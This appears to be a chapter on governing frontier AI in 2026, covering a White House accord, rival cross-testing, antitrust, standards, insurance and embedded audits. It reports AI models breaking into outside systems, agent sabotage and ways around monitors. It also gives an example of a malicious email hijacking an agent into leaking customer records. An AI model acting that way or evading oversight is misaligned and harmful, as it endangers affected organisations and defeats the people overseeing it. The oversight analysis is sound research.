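On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the executives: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They committed their companies to four layers of control.

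The text had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed on the first ones at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What the accord asks for | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
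| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't define an independent auditor either.

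The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A monitor designed to catch only the crudest hacking attempts could therefore pass the audit by catching those. The minimum standards due in January may not prevent this, because they are internal and each of the six companies could adopt a different set. The regular meetings might prevent it if they produced a common minimum.

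OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's claim that their work supports its commitments under the accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible but thinks the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

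Before it signed the accord, Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and its decision to delay its next training run went beyond the accord's terms. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, attended the December meeting, but CNA names no auditor for any of them. In July the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, urged Meta to set up audits of its framework, and could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could block a release over executives' objections. The institute did not grade Nvidia, which scored 50% on the 2023 commitments and zero on the security of model weights.

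Near its end, the accord suggests that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that an administration task force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is therefore due at the beginning of February 2027, just after the last of the companies' deadlines.

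### The Frontier Model Forum and testing a rival's models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on topics such as how to implement a safety framework. In March 2025, it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people who misuse them, and new capabilities of concern.

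The forum's six members took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' ranking, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may help, since the forum gives companies a channel for sharing risk information that most other signatories lacked. But its members are also among the richest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents, and four of them had made the commitments part of their public image from the start. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. An association like this has little power over its members. It can expel a company, but it then loses the information that company was sharing.

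In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results in August. They gave each other access with some of their usual external safeguards switched off, so that the tests would measure the models themselves. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than it had expected to help simulated users with harmful requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. In most of its tests, o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models.

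OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted some attempts to break their safeguards less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

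A rival is a useful tester because it has the skill to find faults and no reason to hide them, but it also has a reason to exaggerate them. OpenAI and Anthropic each published some results that favoured the other, which makes exaggeration less likely. The exercise was still narrow, because it covered models already on the market, each company chose its own tests, and neither could delay a release if it found something alarming. It also depended on goodwill between competitors. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a commercial dispute, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

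### What competition law allows

Two developers run little legal risk if they test each other's models, but much more if they agree to delay releasing them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these almost automatically, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A company can face a fine of $100 million or more, and customers who suffer a loss can sue for three times that amount.

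An agreement to hold back models until a certain date looks like a limit on output. The companies would answer that they were preventing a disaster, and a court might hesitate to condemn such an unusual agreement without a full inquiry. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. Developers who said that competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

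Legal suspicion of cooperation between competitors has a basis in experience, because competitors have also cooperated to hold safety back. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government case alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution-control equipment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. A meeting of AI developers about minimum safeguards could similarly hold safety back by reassuring each company that none of the others will exceed the minimum.

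Other forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems, and warnings about weaknesses in AI models are closely similar. Companies can also develop common tests in an open process and let each developer decide what to do with the results. They run more risk when they exchange launch dates, prices or plans for computing power. Sharing news of a rival's coming capabilities carries a moderate risk, since it may both warn of a danger and reveal a product. The intermediary that Ball suggests could pass on the warning without the commercial details.

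A company may also slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November, because section 1 applies only to agreements. Rivals may follow its example if each decides for itself. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, had proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to ANI, Anthropic committed itself to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. A company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals, but coordination on pace requires the kind of understanding that antitrust law forbids if the companies reach it privately.

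Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development. The Future of Life Institute notes that each did so only on the condition that several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None offered to stop first or defined what would start or end the pause. A simultaneous, verifiable pause would address the fear of being undercut, but a private contract to carry it out would look very much like a cartel agreement, and a court would be unlikely to enforce it against a company that broke it.

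Government can solve this antitrust problem, but a president's signature is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials might have known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The White House Accord therefore doesn't protect its signatories if they move from discussing standards to discussing release dates at their regular meetings. The Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement and state whether it intends to sue, but private parties can still sue whatever it decides.

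Companies have a broad right to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrain competition, so they can jointly ask Congress for limits they could not lawfully impose on one another. The government can also sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. To use it for an agreement on the pace of AI development, the government would have to treat the purpose as national defence, and the attorney general would have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve that purpose. The defence would cover only American antitrust law, so developers that sell in Europe would still have to satisfy the European Commission.

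## Technical standards, certification and insurance

A technical standard is a written specification of good practice agreed by a recognised body. Antitrust law leaves competitors fairly free to agree on one if the process is open. A standard is binding only when a contract or law makes it so. But unlike the 2023 pledges and the White House Accord, which were too vague, it gives auditors, customers and courts a fixed text to check a company against.

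### How committees write standards

The best-known standards body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organisations, one per country. Work begins when a national member or a committee proposes a standard. The committee for that field votes, and the project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and a handful of countries promise to supply experts. The experts write a draft, national members send comments, and the experts revise the text until no important group sustains a serious objection, which ISO calls consensus. The national members then vote on the full draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. At least every five years, the committee decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard.

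The process commonly takes two to three years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, which would mean a 512-fold increase in three years. Detailed requirements may therefore be out of date when they are published, while phrases such as "state of the art" last longer but give companies and auditors little guidance. For similar reasons, Ball doubts that traditional standard-setting can adapt to frontier AI fast enough.

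Countries vote on ISO standards, but ISO doesn't pay the experts who draft them, so most of these experts come from organisations that can spare them. If an engineer who costs her employer $400,000 a year spends one day a week on a standard for three years, the employer spends $240,000 before travel, which a frontier developer could easily afford but a small charity could not. A multinational company can also place staff in several national delegations. The people drafting a standard are therefore likely to work for companies that will have to meet it. They also tend to know the technology best, so excluding them would make the standard worse.

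### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation operates, whereas a performance standard sets a result that a product has to achieve. Trout and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car inspector, who can check whether a car has brakes or measure whether it stops within a set distance.

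Four competing documents now set out good practice for companies that build or use AI. They include the free, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency; STAR for AI from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit; and AIUC-1 from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance. Trout and colleagues compared how all four deal with hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Trout and two of the colleagues disclose that they work for AIUC.

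| Document | Certificate available | Set test results required | Treatment of hallucinations | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | No | No mention; the organisation must define and document how it checks its systems | Probably every five years |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | No | Recommends ways to measure and reduce them | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Yes | No | A general requirement to validate outputs | Unknown |
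| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes | Prescribes safeguards, such as citations that users can see, and tests by a third party | Every quarter |

To obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company chooses which of its activities the certificate will cover and hires a certification body. The body checks that the company has an AI policy, names the people responsible for it, assesses risks and effects on the people affected, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. The body returns every year and repeats the full audit every three years.

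All this makes a company less likely to overlook a risk. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could follow a well-documented process and still release a model that most outside experts would consider too dangerous. The certificate also covers only the activities the company put in scope, and the models may change many times between annual visits. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, but a customer could not have learned from it that Anthropic's models would later break into other organisations' systems.

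Certifiers have also started to sell product tests. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which already certified companies against ISO/IEC 42001, launched three schemes, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One tests whether a finished application, such as a chatbot, gives correct and relevant answers and avoids toxic language. Another assesses how a developer manages the risks of a single product, using the NIST framework and a related ISO standard. The third prepares makers of biometric systems for the EU's rules. These schemes help a buyer choose a customer-service tool, but none of the qualities BSI lists for its chatbot test would reveal whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. A frontier developer could therefore pass that test without assessing the severe risks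 that safety frameworks are meant to address.

### Contracts and courts

A standard most often gains force because someone writes it into a contract. Cyber insurers, for example, may rely on a client's certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security counterpart of 42001. If the certificate has lapsed or the client misdescribed it, the insurer may dispute a claim. Contracts and buyers' habits can make a standard nearly compulsory even where no law requires it. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect its mark. Later, building codes required approved third parties such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify certain products.

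Courts can also give a standard force by treating it as evidence in negligence cases of what a careful company would have done. American judges often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant was negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. If a safeguard costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point, it prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. A company that goes without it is negligent under the formula.

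A certificate doesn't change that calculation, so Trout and colleagues expect that it will almost never decide a case by itself. Hand held in 1932 that an entire industry can be careless. Two tugboats without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most owners did not supply radios, but the court held these owners liable. The records that a company keeps for its certifier may help its defence more than the certificate does, because they show which risks it considered and what it did about them. They could also help a claimant if they show that the company knew of a danger and did nothing about it.

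American courts are likely to give the NIST framework more weight than ISO/IEC 42001. Trout and colleagues base this prediction on cybersecurity cases, in which judges rarely cite the ISO standard and usually use NIST's. Courts and claimants seem to prefer a free text, especially one from a US government body. A developer that buys an ISO certificate to satisfy its customers might therefore find that a court judges its conduct against the NIST framework instead.

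### The European Union's code of practice

A legislature can tell regulators to presume that a company complies with the law if it follows a given standard. The EU does this with harmonised standards. The European Commission asks one of three recognised European standards bodies to write one, national delegations approve it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal duties the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

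No harmonised standard covered the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models when they took effect in August 2025. To fill the gap, thirteen independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil-society groups and others. The Commission's AI Office organised the process, which began in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months late. According to Verdict, the heads of companies such as Airbus and BNP Paribas had urged Brussels to pause, complaining that unclear rules threatened their competitiveness. National standards bodies did not have to vote on the Code, which is partly why it still took much less time than an ISO standard usually does, and also why it is not a harmonised standard.

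The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for those whose models pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under the safety chapter, a provider adopts a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. It assesses each model for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it set in advance, and reports the results to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

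A provider also has to report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. OpenAI's newer governance framework covers manipulation, which its older one does not, probably because manipulation is on the Code's list of risks.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either. These companies must still comply with the EU AI Act if they sell in the EU, but they have to show compliance by other adequate means.

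Signing the Code has a limited legal effect. It creates no duties beyond those in the Act, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. The Commission and a board of national representatives have found the Code adequate, so a provider that follows it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the Act reserves the formal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A provider that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its simplest way of proving that it complies. The Commission can fine it if it has also breached the Act, and must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code when setting the fine.

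This is stronger than the American pledges, because a binding duty backs the voluntary text and an authority can ask questions. Its weakness is that the provider proposes the acceptable level of risk, as it does in its own safety framework. If the AI Office finds that level too lenient, it has to argue from the Act's general wording.

### How an insurer regulates

Insurers have a stake in their clients' safety, but insurance also creates moral hazard, which means people take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Insurance works as regulation only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents more than make up for this reduced care.

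An insurer's influence starts with underwriting, which means deciding whom to cover and on what terms. For an AI agent, the underwriter might ask whether it only recommends actions or carries them out, how often staff overrule it, and who can switch it off. The underwriter might also check that the agent follows the "rule of two", which limits it to two of three powers: handling material from untrusted sources, reading private data, and sending information out or making important changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, follow the instructions hidden in it and send customer records to the attacker, but this attack fails if the agent lacks any one of them.

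An insurer can adjust the premium, exclude a risk or refuse cover. It can also make the client bear part of each loss, inspect the client's systems during the year, and reject a claim if the client broke the policy's terms. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect the nuclear power plants it covers, and their ratings affect the premiums. Most insurers rely more on questionnaires, which clients often answer incorrectly, through misunderstanding or on purpose.

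In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that a regulator needs information to set standards, check conduct and assess harm, and that private insurers in some fields gather and use it better than government does. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. In their view, insurance can replace some safety regulation, and the law in those fields need only apply simple rules about who is liable.

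Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers rarely do so much to reduce risk. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but say this mostly offsets risk that insurance itself created. Competition makes it hard to go further. If one insurer pays engineers to make a factory safer, a rival that didn't pay for the work can win the customer with a lower premium. Insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, and some have helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information instead of preventing harm.

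The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have reason to monitor one another, and the savings from safety research stay within the group. Abraham and Schwarcz also accept that insurers specialising in one industry can be effective. It is unclear whether such an insurer would appear in AI without government help. Trout thinks it would not, at least for catastrophic risks. He works for AIUC, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but his doubts about the voluntary market do little to promote its products.

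### What insurers offer for AI in 2026

Most insurance against AI accidents is what insurers call silent coverage, which comes from policies that don't mention AI. For example, a general liability policy may cover an injury caused by an AI system because nothing in the text excludes it. According to Trout and colleagues, silent coverage accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering AI can't ask about safeguards or charge more when they are missing, so silent coverage creates moral hazard without offsetting it.

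Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a company that writes standard policy wording and is unrelated to the standards body ISO, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from general liability policies, while the other two are narrower. American insurers rely heavily on the office's forms, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to almost any use of AI, including a client's failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated.

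Nobody yet knows how far the exclusions will spread. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quoted a lawyer who expected rapid adoption but thought that some insurers would hold back to keep customers, or cover AI for an extra premium. An exclusion may make a company more careful, because the company now bears the loss itself. But the insurer no longer has a reason to inspect the company's systems, and the company may be unable to pay the victims of an accident.

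A few insurers now explicitly cover AI failures such as hallucinations and data leaks, with limits of up to $50 million. That is 5% of the $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophic incident under California's SB 53.

AIUC has tried to build the standard, the audit and the insurance together. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Companies that want an AIUC-1 certificate submit their agents to an audit and thousands of simulated attacks. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain an insurance policy based on the certificate, after more than 5,000 simulations, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Since June 2026, certified companies have been able to display the mark in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry (Cloud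 Security Alliance, 2026).

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while outside auditors collect the evidence and write reports. Critics compare this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on certified agents that fail. How reassuring this is depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears itself and how much it passes to other insurers. Auditors' independence is a wider problem because companies usually choose and pay their auditors, but most auditors do not sell insurance.

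AIUC-1 applies to companies that build or use agents on top of frontier models and contains no controls for the developers of those models. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, because a single fault could affect thousands of policyholders simultaneously. So the AI insurance on sale in 2026 may improve how a bank sets up its chatbot, but it puts little pressure on the company that trained the model.

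### The catastrophe problem

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company has only $50 billion to lose, so its own expected loss is $50 million. A gap like this arises whenever the possible harm far exceeds what the company owns. An insurer that promises to pay up to $1 billion expects to lose $1 million a year and would charge about that much, before adding costs and profit.

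Now suppose that a safeguard would cut the chance in half and cost $100 million a year.

| Whose loss | Most it can lose | Expected yearly loss | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $500 million | $250 million |
| The developer | $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million |
| The insurer | $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million |

The safeguard's benefit to society is two and a half times its cost, but neither the developer nor the insurer would pay for it out of self-interest. The insurer could offer a discount of at most half a million dollars. If the disaster happened, the victims could recover at most $51 billion, about a tenth of their losses.

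Real insurers would charge far more than $1 million, because they would not trust the 0.1% estimate. Three years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence for it, since the probability of such a run is 99.7% if the yearly chance is 0.1%, and still 97% if the yearly chance is 1%. Ruling out a 1% chance with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and by then the models would be completely different. Trout gathered from conversations with insurers that a few might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for 6–10% of the limit each year. Ordinary cyber insurance usually costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. At 6–10%, $300 million of AI cover would cost $18–30 million a year, against an expected loss of $300,000 in the example.

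The other difficulty is that losses can occur together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, their insurer expects ten claims and will almost never see more than twenty, so $200 million is enough in nearly every year. If all the companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a single year about once a century, which would bankrupt an insurer with $200 million. Three developers' models account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so the second case is a realistic worry.

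The richest developers have little use for the insurance now available. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion, and judges that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves. Insurance would do more for the victims of smaller developers, because some of those developers could not pay that much.

### Compulsory cover, pools and a state backstop

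Trout proposes that the law require a few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes, with limits of at least $2 billion. Insurers normally exclude weapons of mass destruction and the failure of critical infrastructure, but these policies would have to cover both. Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would not challenge the parent's judgement. A mandate covering many companies for many small harms, with limits of about $100 million, would be easier for insurers to supply, but Trout argues that it would change little because existing policies already cover most small accidents. His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues that a mandate also keeps careful companies in the market. If cover is voluntary and everyone pays the same price, careful companies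 tend to drop out, leaving the insurer with the riskiest clients.

In the invented example, $2 billion of cover raises the insurer's expected loss to $2 million, which is still tiny compared with $500 million. Even a premium many times higher than the expected loss would not make the developer bear the full cost of the risk, so a mandate would have to work mainly through inspections and conditions. Trout also expects private insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million. He proposes encouraging the developers to form a mutual, and threatening to make the insurance industry cover them jointly if they do not.

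A mutual would change the incentives more than a bigger policy. Suppose six developers each promise to pay $10 billion if any of them causes a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so. Every member then expects to pay about $60 million a year, of which $50 million comes from its rivals' accidents. That gives each member a strong reason to ask what safeguards the others have, though they would need legal protection to discuss safeguards so closely. The pool would hold $60 billion, enough to cover 12% of the harm in the example. A mutual might also resist higher safety standards. If courts judge negligence by what the industry usually does, an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit its losses by keeping that standard low. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

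Under the Price-Anderson Act in the United States, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, nuclear operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with the rest. Nuclear insurers also use peer reviews of the plants. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI, and mention catastrophe bonds as a further source of money. Investors in these bonds lose their capital if a defined disaster happens, but someone still has to estimate how likely that disaster is before the bonds can be sold.

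A state backstop can make moral hazard worse if developers get it free. The federal programme for terrorism insurance, created after the attacks of September 2001, is a subsidy, and there is evidence that it has made moral hazard worse. Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income. Trout suggests that a government could charge developers a premium according to their risk. In the example, a premium of $500 million would fall by $250 million if the developer adopted the $100 million safeguard, so the developer would adopt it. To set that premium, however, the government would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and how much each safeguard reduces it, with no more loss data than private insurers have.

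## Independent audits and evaluators inside the companies

Anyone assessing a developer's risks, such as an insurer, customer or state, needs information that the developer holds. Outside evaluators can collect some of it, and during 2026 a few evaluators worked on site at Anthropic and OpenAI. People often call all such work "auditing", although the checks rely on very different kinds of evidence.

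### Four kinds of check

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an interface, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research nonprofit GovAI. The developer supplies a connection to a model, and the evaluator sends it tasks and studies the answers. METR's *Updates* page lists pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Such a test can prove that a model can do something dangerous but, like OpenAI's own tests, it sets only a lower bound on the model's abilities. It also reveals little about how the developer uses the model.

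Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The trouble that led OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, however, arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further than a final test for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the text that a model produces while it works through a problem.

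A reviewer can instead examine the developer's own safety argument. When METR did this for Anthropic in 2025, it saw internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. The reviewer can judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion but does not build an independent case, so both may miss a danger that the company never considered. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that automated research by its models posed a very low catastrophic risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

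A compliance audit compares a company's conduct with a stated rule, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious security alert. An auditor could draw 100 of these alerts at random from the logs, check the times, and report that staff had met the deadline in 97 cases. This would support a firm conclusion about whether the company followed the rule in the period audited, but not about whether 30 minutes is short enough.

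In an embedded assessment, outsiders usually work in the developer's offices, with much the same access to systems, documents and colleagues as an employee. They can try to get past a monitor in the setting where it runs, ask an engineer why it failed, and follow up on things they had not planned to look for. This lets them judge whether safeguards work in practice, which no test through an interface can establish. Their conclusions apply only to the systems and weeks they covered.

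Even with generous access, an evaluator who reads a sample of transcripts cannot rule out rare sabotage. If it reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts of agents' work and finds no attempt at sabotage, it can be 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than about 0.1% of runs. If the company's agents complete 10 million runs a month, there could still be up to 10,000 attempts a month. The calculation does not hold if the company chose the transcripts.

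### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report can rarely tell how deep the audit went, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage previously led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an AI auditing institute that launched the same month, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

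Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, with roughly the access that the best outside testers already had. At Levels 2 and 3, the auditor sees progressively more of the company's non-public information and takes less on trust. At Level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This level is meant to provide assurance strong enough for a treaty in which each country assumes that the other may cheat. Brundage and his co-authors recommend Level 1 as the baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

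The scale is useful because two auditors can both report "no serious problems" and mean different things. An auditor who accepted the company's list of its models has not ruled out that the list is missing one. An auditor working at Level 4 would check the list against something the company can't easily fake, such as records of how its computing power was used.

### Seven decisions about an embedded assessment

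Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions, and their answers provide a standard for judging the agreements the companies signed later that autumn.

The GovAI paper recommends that assessments cover at least three areas: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, including whether staff act on the alerts; the restrictions on those agents and whether agents can get around them; and alignment, which an evaluator would test throughout a model's life instead of only at the end. All three concern the company's own use of AI, where the paper expects risks to appear unexpectedly and where outsiders can see least. It proposes that later assessments cover more, such as the security of model weights.

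Evaluators can gather information from infrastructure, people and documents. The paper recommends giving them the same access as employees who do comparable risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If an evaluator asks for more, the developer should agree or give a specific reason for refusing. Contracts usually put the burden on the outsider, who gets only the access listed in the text.

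An assessment can last a fixed time, continue for as long as the evaluators need, or run continuously. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous work because models and safeguards change quickly. A six-week visit covers about 12% of a year, and a company could tighten its procedures only for those weeks. The timing of a visit matters for the same reason. A developer may invite evaluators when it likes, at regular intervals or after an incident, or it may let them arrive unannounced. Where continuous work is not yet possible, they recommend regular visits, with extra ones after serious incidents.

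Companies and evaluators should agree on terms for access, security, independence and legal protection before the engagement begins. Companies reasonably fear that an evaluator who sits among engineers may overhear things unrelated to the assessment and may next work for a rival. The paper suggests supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated teams, limiting what they take off site, and agreeing on how long they must wait before joining a competitor.

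Public disclosure of an assessment can range from nothing, to the fact that it took place, to a summary of its findings, to a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information under a narrow rule, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions.

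The paper proposes that a senior employee be formally accountable for responding when an evaluator finds something serious, and that unresolved concerns go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would also publish its plan for acting on the recommendations. Under the proposal, reports would go to government only at a later stage, when other mechanisms have failed. That is probably the weakest part of the proposal. A board can overrule an executive, but it answers to the same company, and an evaluator whose warning the board ignores could only go public.

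### The arrangements of 2026

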